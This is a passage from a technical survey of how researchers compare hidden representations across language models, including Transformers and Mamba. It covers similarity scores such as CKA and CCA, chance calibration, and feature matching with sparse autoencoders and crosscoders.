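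Fitting a linear map from one model's states to the other's has a different problem, analysed in *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024), which is that the result depends on the direction. If model B's states contain all of model A's entries plus some others, a map from B to A can be perfect while a map from A to B cannot. Fitting a map on both sides doesn't help, because the maps can shrink both sets of states until the distance between them is almost zero, whichever two models are compared. Allowing only maps that preserve distances gives a measure that is the same in both directions.

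### Four scores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average correlation,

CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

where p is the smaller of the two widths. Every pair counts equally, even one that accounts for a tiny part of the variance. A variant called SVCCA first drops the directions with the least variance. Another, PWCCA, gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original columns, and its result depends on which model comes first.

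Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares relations between inputs. The dot products between all pairs of hidden states in a model form a table with one row and one column per input. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between two such tables after centring. In terms of X and Y,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

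where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. High-variance directions contribute most, so a few of them can determine the result.

Procrustes distance measures what remains after rotating Y to fit X as closely as possible. If both tables first have their overall size set to 1, it is

d = √(2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Lower values mean greater similarity. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) cites a general solution to the rotation problem that Schönemann published in 1966.

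Nearest-neighbour overlap needs only a ranking of distances. For each input i, it takes the k inputs with the closest hidden states in each model and computes the shared fraction:

overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

All four scores stay the same under rotation and scaling, but only CCA stays the same under every invertible linear map. A small example shows that such a map can change neighbour overlap, although Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe this score as unaffected by global linear transformations.

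### One example with four results

Suppose three words have the hidden states −1, 0 and 1 in model A, which has a width of one. Model B has a width of two, with the states (−1, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 1). Its first column is the same as model A's, and its second is uncorrelated with the first. Here YᵀX contains 2 and 0, XᵀX is 2, and YᵀY has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

CKA = 4 / (2 × √(2² + 6²)) ≈ 0.32

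Dividing the second column by ten turns the 6 into 0.06 and raises CKA to almost exactly 1, even though the information in model B is unchanged.

Whitening removes such differences in variance. It multiplies the states by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. Every direction then has the same variance, and no two directions correlate. After whitening, CKA is 0.71 for both versions of model B. It is below 1 because B still has a direction that A lacks.

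| Score | Original B | Second column divided by 10 | Both models whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Shared nearest neighbour, first and last word | Neither | Both | Undefined |

In model A, the nearest neighbour of the first word is the middle word. In the original model B it is the last word, at a distance of 2 compared with 3.2 for the middle word. Shrinking the second column brings the middle word closer, so an invertible linear map has changed the neighbours. (The middle word's own neighbours tie in every version, so the table leaves it out.)

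Whitening turns any three points that don't lie on a line into an equilateral triangle, so model B's three states end up equally far apart and no word has a nearest neighbour. The whitened CKA of 0.71 and the CCA of 1 would also be the same for any model B with two independent columns. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that a score unchanged by any invertible linear map gives the same result for every representation whose width is at least the number of inputs. If the columns are centred, this also happens when there is one more input than the width. Comparing BERT's 768-number states by CCA therefore requires many more than 768 words.

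### ELMo, GPT, BERT and XLNet in 2020

Wu and colleagues applied these scores to ten pre-trained models: three versions of ELMo, the first GPT, two sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of XLNet. One ELMo version was a Transformer, and the other two were recurrent. The inputs were the words of the Penn Treebank's development set, which is English newspaper text. This set has tens of thousands of words, a number much larger than the width of any of the models. A second collection of text gave consistent results.

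Whole layers were fairly similar across architectures when measured with CKA, although individual neurons were not. Similarity was greatest in the lower layers, where the hidden states are still close to the input words that all the models share. Neighbouring layers were also more alike than distant ones, which is consistent with layers in BERT's two sizes matching at equal relative depth.

The Transformer version of ELMo partly separates the effect of architecture from that of training objective. Like the recurrent ELMo models, it learned to predict the next and the previous word. Its hidden states were most similar to theirs, and more similar to GPT's than to those of BERT or XLNet, although all three are Transformers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the objective has a considerable effect on hidden states. The similarity to GPT is better evidence for this than the similarity to the other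 ELMo models, because GPT also predicts the next word but learned from different text, while the ELMo models shared training text. Wu and colleagues also cite Voita and colleagues, who found that changing the objective altered a Transformer's hidden states more than changing the random seed did.

Not all smaller studies find similarity across architectures. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) trained small recurrent networks on three simple tasks, and both SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by architecture. In the heatmaps that Wu and colleagues published, "similar" means a brighter colour than other pairs, and there is no agreed threshold.

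They also compared BERT and XLNet before and after fine-tuning. The top layers changed most, as Kovaleva and colleagues had found for BERT's attention weights. This suggested testing fine-tuning with half of the 12-layer model frozen.

| Layers of BERT frozen | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43 | 84.05 | 91.40 | 91.00 |
| Bottom 6 | 93.00 | 84.00 | 91.80 | 90.71 |
| Top 6 | 91.97 | 82.53 | 90.13 | 90.61 |

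Freezing the bottom half barely lowered accuracy and eliminated more than half of the backward computation. On SST-2, the model classified about five more sentences correctly, too few to count as an improvement. For XLNet on QQP, freezing the bottom half lowered accuracy by 1.5 points while freezing the top half did not lower it, so the similarity scores were a useful but unreliable guide.

### Neighbours in 24 newer models

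Wu and colleagues had seen the pattern of equal relative depth clearly in only some pairs of models. Wolfram and Schein found it in every pair among 24 Transformers from five developers. They compared hidden states at the last token of each of 2,048 web texts, using neighbour overlap with k = 10. Earlier studies of language models had often used scores that did not reveal the pattern.

In the earlier example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours, whereas chance would give about 0.05. The neighbours had little to do with climbing, the subject of the text, but many ended with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter. The hidden states came from the last token, so the ending of a text probably influenced them strongly.

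This feature cannot explain the agreement at later layers. The ten neighbours at Llama's layer 30 were completely different from those at layer 10, yet six of them matched the neighbours at Gemma's layer 40. The two models therefore seem to go through a similar sequence of arrangements, rather than keeping one obvious grouping throughout. All 24 models are Transformers, so the result does not show whether recurrent models follow the same sequence.

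### How Transformers and Mamba spread their variance

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that Transformers and state-space models differ in overall shape. They passed about 500,000 tokens of educational web text through two Transformers (Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B), two state-space models (Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B), and a hybrid (Jamba2-3B).

The shape in question is anisotropy, the concentration of hidden states along a few directions. One measure is the share of variance along the single strongest direction. Another, RankMe, estimates how many directions a model uses effectively:

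RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

Here σᵢ are the singular values of the table of hidden states. If ten of them are equal and the rest are zero, RankMe is 10. For model B in the three-word example, RankMe is 1.93 and the strongest direction has 75% of the variance. After the second column shrinks, RankMe falls to 1.52 and the strongest direction's share rises to 97%.

The Transformers had a much larger share of variance in one direction. The state-space models had a higher RankMe than Transformers of the same size in all but the final layers. In Jamba2, RankMe dropped and the share of variance in the strongest direction rose after each attention layer, and the Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. The Jamba2 result is better evidence that attention concentrates variance, because it compares layers within one model trained on one set of data. It is still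 only observational, because nobody replaced Jamba2's attention layers to see whether the pattern disappeared.

Hidden states can differ in shape but have similar capacity. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained a small network to compress each layer's states to a fixed number of values and then restore them. They put the restored state of one token back into the model and measured how much the predictions changed. The changes were similar in both architectures, except at Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive. Without that layer, the changes at matching layers had a correlation of 0.86 with a 64-value bottleneck and 0.91 with a 512-value one. The rank-limited probes described earlier also gave similar accuracy in the two architectures.

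### Local agreement between Transformers and Mamba

Ordinary CKA is a poor choice for these two architectures because the Transformer's strongest direction dominates it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore whitened both models' states, using covariances estimated on general text, and computed CKA separately for sentences about each relation, such as occupations or official languages. Similarity was high within single relations and much lower on general text. The gap was also present without whitening, when similarity averaged 0.78 across layers within single relations and 0.52 on general text.

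Two other factors could have contributed to it. One is that CKA rises by chance when there are few inputs. For unrelated random states with d entries and n inputs, it is about d / (n + d). The sentences come from a collection with at most 1,000 facts per relation, while the comparison on general text used 10,000 tokens. At a width of 2,048, whitened random states would therefore have a CKA of at least 0.67 on the sentences and about 0.17 on general text. Real states use their directions less evenly, which lowers both figures, but the first is still higher. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report low variation across samples, but this does not rule out the effect, because a bias can be similar in every sample.

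The other factor is that the hidden states came from the answer itself, as in the probing experiment. In a relation such as official language, many sentences share the same answer. Two models that both separate "English" from "French" will then have a high CKA, even if they have little else in common.

Neighbour overlap on 10,000 general tokens was also high at matching depths, both for Pythia and Mamba and for Falcon and FalconMamba. Chance overlap would be 0.001. But "the" occurs a few hundred times in a text of that length, and its nearest neighbours may be other occurrences of "the". The finding would be stronger if neighbours with the same token were excluded. It shows that the architectures group tokens similarly, but not how much of the grouping depends on context.

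Pythia's published training checkpoints show when the agreement emerged. Measured by neighbours and CKA, Pythia resembled the finished Mamba after 5,000 steps, about 4% of training. The share of variance in its strongest direction settled only about 25% of the way through training. The early resemblance fits the idea that much of the local agreement concerns word identity, which a model can learn quickly.

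### What happens by the last layer

Hoang and colleagues measured the same kind of effective rank in 21 models, but within single texts of 2,000 tokens instead of across a whole corpus. They divided it by the largest possible value, so 1 means an equal spread over all available directions. The recurrent models had a slightly higher average peak than the Transformers, 0.493 against 0.476, but kept 55.2% of it at the output, while the Transformers kept 87.3%. This agrees with Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, whose state-space models also lost their lead in the final layers.

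The averages conceal large differences within each family:

| Model | Kind | Peak effective rank | Share kept at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Transformer | 0.470 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Transformer | 0.571 | 63.2% |
| Mamba-1.4B | State-space | 0.558 | 35.4% |
| Mamba-3 MIMO-1.5B | State-space | 0.559 | 63.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet-1.3B | Other recurrent | 0.431 | 92.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Hybrid | 0.489 | 82.9% |
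| Falcon-H1-1.5B | Hybrid | 0.495 | 15.2% |

Gated DeltaNet is recurrent and keeps nearly as much as Pythia, so recurrence does not by itself cause the loss. With randomly reset weights, the recurrent models had the higher average rank at the output, which suggests that training causes the loss. Hoang and colleagues constructed a Mamba-2 block that makes two tokens' states more alike when applied repeatedly. This proves that such a block can compress its states, but not that trained models do so for this reason. Part of the measured loss may come from the final normalisation, which the last measurement includes.

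Effective rank is also a poor guide to what a layer contains. In the key–value task described earlier, effective rank fell to just 10.0% of its peak in Mamba2-2.7B and 11.7% in its counterpart with attention. But a probe on the last layer still found the answer's position with 55.1% accuracy in the first model and 90.8% in the second.

Hoang and colleagues also measured how steadily hidden states change with depth. They took the difference between each layer and the midpoint of its two neighbours, then divided it by the overall variation, so lower values mean steadier change. Among models with 24 layers, the recurrent ones scored 0.244 to 0.263 and the two Transformers scored 0.289 and 0.324. Because the ratio adds up absolute changes entry by entry, rotating the hidden states can change it, although scaling them does not. Some of the difference in scores could therefore come from how each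 model's variation lines up with its axes.

### Testing the scores themselves

CKA became popular after Kornblith and colleagues showed that it could match corresponding layers of image networks trained from different random starts, where scores based on CCA failed. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 scores more broadly. The language part of this benchmark uses BERT, its smaller relative ALBERT, and SmolLM2-1.7B, on film reviews and sentence pairs.

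Two of the six tests compare models that differ only in their random seeds. With a good score, two models should come out as less similar the more their accuracies or individual predictions differ. Three tests use groups of models with deliberate differences in training. One varies the share of random labels, another plants a shortcut that reveals the label in some of the training data, and the third varies the amount of altered text in the training data. Models from the same group should come out as more similar than models from different groups. The last test checks whether similarity within a network falls as layers get farther apart.

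The table gives the results for BERT on SST-2, using the marker's hidden state. The columns for accuracy, predictions and layer order contain correlations, and the other columns measure how well the score separates the groups. The best possible value is 1 in every column.

| Score | Accuracy | Predictions | Random labels | Shortcuts | Altered text | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
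| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, sizes set to 1 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes, original sizes | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The Jaccard version of neighbour overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. If two lists of ten neighbours share seven, the score is 7/13, or 0.54.

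CKA ranked first for language across all the tests, models and datasets because it rarely did badly, though it is not the sole best measure in any column of this table. PWCCA put BERT's layers in perfect order, but the pairs of models it scored as more alike tended to make more different predictions. The two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether the researcher equalises overall size first, and this changed the result for random labels from 0.49 to 0.86.

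Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation for language models. Either is a reasonable default for comparing architectures, but their benchmark doesn't test them for this purpose. Each test compares models that share an architecture, none of the language models is an LSTM or a Mamba, and every test except the one for layer order uses only the last layer.

A few extreme inputs can also distort CKA. Suppose two models assign unrelated random vectors of width 768 and length 1 to each of 1,000 tokens. Their CKA is about 0.43 by chance. If the first token's vector is ten times as long in both models, CKA rises to about 0.88, although the other 999 tokens' vectors are still unrelated. Neighbour overlap would hardly change, because one token can affect only a few lists of neighbours. Real models have such outliers, including the long Qwen vectors that Jiralerspong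 and Bricken left out of training, so anyone reporting CKA should repeat the calculation without the longest vectors.

### Correcting for chance

The chance level of CKA would matter less if it were the same for all models, but it grows with their width. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to the table of covariances between the two models' entries. For unrelated states with independent entries of variance 1, the expected sum of its squares is

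d_X · d_Y / (n − 1)

where d_X and d_Y are the widths. The sum is not zero, because thousands of small accidental correlations add up. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of k / (n − 1), which doesn't depend on width at all.

Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers also inflates the similarity score, more so for deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from. But this inflation grows slowly: the upper limit that Gröger and colleagues derive for it increases with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so it is about 13% higher for two 24-layer models than for two 12-layer ones.

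One remedy for the width problem is an unbiased estimate of CKA, such as the one in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), which makes the result independent of the number of inputs processed at once. Gröger and colleagues propose a method that works for any score:

1. Compute the score for the correctly matched inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model, so that its states no longer belong to the same inputs, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
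3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as the threshold τ, which unrelated models would exceed at most 5% of the time.
4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

A score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 gives a calibrated score of 0.27. To compare best-matching layers, the researcher applies the same shuffle to all layers of one model and records the highest score after each shuffle. The threshold then accounts for high scores that arise by chance when searching for the best match.

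Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model processes text and another processes images. The original evidence included comparisons of 204 pairs, each made up of a language model and a vision model, on 1,024 images with matching text. Some of the models' hidden states had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs.

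| Score | Correlation with language ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Better language models seemed more similar to vision models by every score, but much of the trend in CKA and Procrustes distance came from width and depth. A version of CKA that emphasises small distances showed no alignment after calibration. As language models improve, inputs that are neighbours in their hidden states are increasingly also neighbours in those of vision models, but the distances between inputs do not increasingly match. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found something similar for Transformers and Mamba. However, the evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing text and images, and two language models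 given the same text may well have more in common than which inputs are neighbours.

Later replies narrow the claim further. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the original argument's idealised analysis implies that models agree on distances, but its main measure, neighbour overlap, can be high even when distances differ. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. It suggests analysing what representations do in a task.

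Calibrating a similarity score by shuffling assumes that any input could change places with any other, which is false for words from the same sentence. Gröger and colleagues say that such grouped data require restricted shuffles. A comparison of two language models also needs a stricter baseline than "no relationship", because two models that recognised only individual words and ignored context would easily pass it. A stricter baseline could come from shuffling hidden states only among occurrences of the same word. If "bank" occurs 40 times, each of its states in one model would swap places with another state for "bank". A score above the resulting threshold would be evidence that the models represent context similarly.

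## Matching individual neurons and learned features

Researchers match units smaller than a layer to find which parts of two models correspond, because a similarity score for whole layers doesn't show this. They started with single neurons and now mostly use features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns from a model's hidden states.

### Why neurons match poorly

Wu and colleagues treated each entry of a hidden state as a neuron. For every neuron in one layer, they found the neuron in another layer whose values correlated most strongly with its own over the test words, then averaged these best correlations. The average was high between layers of the same model and low between different models, even where the layers were fairly similar by CKA.

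The high scores within a model come partly from the residual stream, which carries each entry from layer to layer. No such link exists between the entries of two different models. Suppose one model's states are a randomly rotated copy of another's, with 768 uncorrelated entries of equal variance. A typical entry's best correlation with any single entry in the other model is about 0.11, although a weighted sum of all 768 entries reproduces it exactly.

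Wu and colleagues also predicted each neuron from all the neurons in a layer of another model. Similarity between models was higher on this measure than on any of their others. The information in a neuron therefore usually exists in the other model too, but is spread over many neurons.

The neurons in a Transformer's feed-forward layers have fixed axes because the non-linear function acts on each value separately, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Mamba has no feed-forward layers, so the nearest equivalents are the values that come out of the non-linear functions inside its blocks. Wang and colleagues matched the feed-forward neurons of Pythia-160M with these values in Mamba-130M. The neurons' best matches had a mean correlation of 0.291, compared with 0.078 in a random baseline, and fewer than 15% of the neurons had a match above 0.4.

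### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A model can represent more properties than its hidden state has entries if it gives each property its own direction and only a few properties are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. For a hidden state x, it computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The vector dᵢ is the feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstructed state. A constant vector is often added to the sum. Training minimises

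‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term favors accurate reconstruction, and the second, an L1 penalty, favors few and small activations. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce the state (2, 2) with activations of 2 each, a total of 4. The direction (0.71, 0.71) can reproduce it alone with an activation of 2.83. If many states lie along this diagonal, the penalty favors a feature in that direction. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

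Comparing learned features instead of neurons avoids the problem of axes, because a feature's activations don't depend on the choice of axes. If a model's hidden states are rotated, rotating the autoencoder's weights in the same way leaves every feature activation unchanged. Researchers can therefore compare features in two models by the tokens on which they are active, without aligning the two hidden spaces.

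### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues chose two models with the same tokeniser and the same training text. They trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. Then they matched the features as follows:

1. Run both models on the same 1 million tokens of web text.
2. Record the activation of every feature at every token.
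3. Correlate each Pythia feature with all the features in all 24 Mamba layers, a total of 589,824 candidates.
4. Keep the highest correlation.

The score for Pythia feature i is its maximum pairwise correlation,

ρᵢ = maxⱼ E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the activations of the Pythia feature and a Mamba feature, μ their means and σ their standard deviations.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also matched Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. The table gives the mean scores for the main test and four variations.

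| Test | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythias | Two sets of dictionaries, one Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Top-k autoencoders | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Computer code as input | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

In the main test, retraining only the autoencoders lowers the score from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.044. This last drop is between 0.03 and 0.06 in every row. More than 60% of Pythia's features match a Mamba feature about as well as they match one in the second Pythia, with a difference of less than 0.05.

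The direction of the search matters more than this drop. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's features gave a mean of 0.74, slightly above the 0.71 to 0.72 between the two Pythias. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which are easier to match. Agreement between Pythia and RWKV, another recurrent design, was weaker, at 0.61 starting from Pythia's features and 0.49 starting from RWKV's.

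Most matching features were at the same relative depth in both models, so a feature in layer 3 of Pythia usually matched one around layer 6 of Mamba. The correspondence was looser near the input, where features in the first five layers of Mamba tended to match those in the first two layers of Pythia.

The best-matched features were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token. A pair for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83, while a pair for kinds of intellectual works, such as hymns and treatises, had only 0.36. Features with correlations below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. GPT-4o's complexity ratings supported the pattern that simpler features match better, although they explained only 29% of the variance in human ratings of 64 features.

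A low correlation between two complex features is ambiguous. The features may have different themes, or they may share an abstract theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

A high score can also come from features that only detect particular tokens. Two models with a shared tokeniser can both have a feature for an opening bracket without using any context. A useful extra baseline would correlate each Pythia feature with the presence of each token in the vocabulary, to show how much of the 0.681 comes from token identity.

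### What taking a maximum does to the score

Picking the best match among many features inflates the score by chance, as picking the best pair of layers does, and the inflation is greatest for rare features. Suppose each feature is active on only two random tokens out of a million, and equally active on both. Two features that share one of these tokens have a correlation of about 0.5. Among 589,824 unrelated candidates, about two would share a token with a given feature by chance, so that feature's best match would usually score at least 0.5.

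To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's features with random autoencoders that had the same number of features and the same sparsity as Mamba's. They repeated this 16 times and estimated that a random autoencoder's mean score would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. Chance therefore can't explain the observed mean of 0.681, though it could still explain individual matches between rare features.

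Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, so a search for matches in Mamba has twice as many candidate features. This may make the effect of switching architecture look smaller than it is.

Taking the maximum also lets many features choose the same partner. If Pythia had 50 features for opening brackets and Mamba had one, all 50 could score close to 1. This kind of duplication probably happens, because a property that persists in the residual stream can have a feature in every layer's dictionary. The Hungarian algorithm prevents shared partners by finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. But if one dictionary splits a feature into several parts, one-to-one matching can pair only one of those parts with the whole feature in the other dictionary.

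Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, work out the effect of such a split. If a feature divides into n equally important parts, each active in different contexts, its similarity to any one part is

1 / √n

Similarity here is the cosine between activations, which for sparse features is close to their correlation. A feature split into four equal parts therefore has a best match of only 0.5, even though the parts together cover all of its activations. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature does not activate wherever a more specific one is active. For example, a feature for words starting with L might be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

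Suvorikova and colleagues instead divide each feature's match among several features in the other dictionary. They give every feature a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total squared activation. An algorithm then distributes the weights of one dictionary over the other to minimize the weighted sum of 2(1 − similarity) across matched pairs. No feature can receive more than its own weight, so 50 bracket features could not all be matched to one counterpart. A feature that the other dictionary splits in four could send a quarter of its weight to each part. They tested this on dictionaries for the same model, but the version based on activations needs only matched tokens, so it should also work for Pythia and Mamba.

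### A search for features that only Mamba has

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, looked for Mamba features with no counterpart in a Transformer. They compared features from near the middle of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They scored each pair of features with the Jaccard index of the sets of tokens on which each feature is active.

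Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a Pythia feature. But the best matches scored only between 0.234 and 0.412, and they counted anything above 0.35 as aligned. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that each is active on only about half of the tokens that activate the other. They took the threshold from the observed scores and acknowledge that they had no chance distribution to compare it with. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the features are active.

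The three features below the threshold responded to formatting. One was active on the "External links" headings at the end of Wikipedia articles and another on slashes in web addresses. The third responded to slashes, hyphens and parts of foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size memory forces it to combine such details into one feature.

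However, the Mamba dictionary had 12,288 features and the Pythia dictionary 32,768, and a smaller dictionary could by itself combine unrelated details in one feature. Unequal dictionaries also led to the withdrawal of the earlier feature count. Nagaraj and colleagues rightly call this part of their analysis hypothesis-generating. A proper test would use dictionaries of equal size and many more features.

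### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models instead of matching two finished dictionaries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they called a preliminary note. In the version that Jiralerspong and Bricken used, each model has its own encoder. The crosscoder averages the two encoders' raw activations for each feature and keeps the largest averages, about 200 per token. Each model's decoder then reconstructs that model's hidden state from these shared values.

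Feature i thus has one activation but two directions, dᵢᴬ in model A and dᵢᴮ in model B. Their lengths indicate which model uses the feature:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, a value near 1 a feature exclusive to A, and a value near 0 a feature exclusive to B.

Training favours shared features because it minimises the sum of both models' errors. Suppose a shared feature would reduce the error by 1 in each model, and an exclusive one would reduce it by 1.5 in model A. If the crosscoder has room for only one of them, it learns the shared feature, which reduces the total by 2, even though the exclusive one would reduce model A's error more. In a standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had a mean R of only 0.89. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that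 exclusive features also tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder removes this competition by dividing the dictionary before training. Of its 131,072 features, 5% can reconstruct only model A, another 5% only model B, and the remaining 90% both. The loss is

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖²

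plus a small term that revives inactive features. The reconstruction x̂_A uses only A's own features and the shared ones, and x̂_B only B's own and the shared ones. Model B's error therefore has no influence on A's exclusive features, and these have a length of exactly zero in B.

### Recovery of exclusive features

To test the design against known answers, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated 800 million pairs of artificial hidden states from 2,048 concepts. Each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and 102 of the concepts occurred in only one of the two artificial models. They applied a random linear map and a constant shift to the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. A feature counted as recovering a concept if the cosine between their directions was above 0.8.

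The dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the dedicated version. However, the dedicated version generally produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in an exclusive section or features that matched no concept.

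Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. It is less suitable for comparing architectures, because a reader could mistake each false positive for an effect of the architecture. The researcher also sets the number of exclusive features in advance. The crosscoder can fill the 6,554 places reserved for each model even if the models hardly differ, so the count can't measure how different they are.

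In real models, the dedicated version found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and for American exceptionalism in Llama. The Qwen feature appeared in all five training runs, which varied the seed and the size of the exclusive sections, and the Llama feature appeared in four. Most features in the exclusive sections did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Even a real exclusive feature is only a direction in one model without a linear counterpart in the other, which may still represent the same concept in another way.

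Jiralerspong and Bricken compare four Transformers from different developers, although they call the comparison "cross-architecture". The closest test with a recurrent design comes from *SharedSAE*, which trained one dictionary on four Transformers and froze it. *SharedSAE* then added a fifth model, Qwen3.5-2B, by training only a new encoder and decoder. Three-quarters of this model's blocks use linear attention, which carries context in a fixed-size state. The shared dictionary explained 97% as much of the variance in the model's hidden states as a dictionary trained for that model alone.

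This shows that one set of features can describe both designs, but not that the models developed the same features independently, because training rewarded each of the original four for using features that could also reconstruct the others. Selecting features jointly for all four models also inflated the correlations, since it made each feature active on the same tokens in every model. A rival method scored higher than SharedSAE under joint selection but lower when features were selected separately for each model. With separate selection, each model used 128 features per token, of which an average of 59 were shared by all four.

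*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) converts the hidden states of several models to a common form and then trains one ordinary autoencoder on them. For matched inputs, two models shared about 24 of their 32 most active features (a Jaccard index of about 0.6). The overlap was equally high for pairs that included a model the autoencoder had not seen in training.

### Are features a model's own units?

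All these comparisons assume that an autoencoder finds units that exist in the model, in which case two autoencoders trained on the same hidden states should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights and by decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of features were shared for a layer of Pythia-160M and 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they weren't all noise.

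These figures look much worse than Wang and colleagues' 0.806 for two sets of dictionaries, but the tests differ. Wang and colleagues searched all layers for similar activations, and their autoencoders used the L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than top-k. Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that agreement in direction and agreement in activation are independent. Two features can have the same direction but never be active together, or always be active together but have perpendicular directions.

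Dictionary size also affects what counts as a feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first one in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Many features were combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, so they were not the smallest units. Smaller dictionaries also missed some features.

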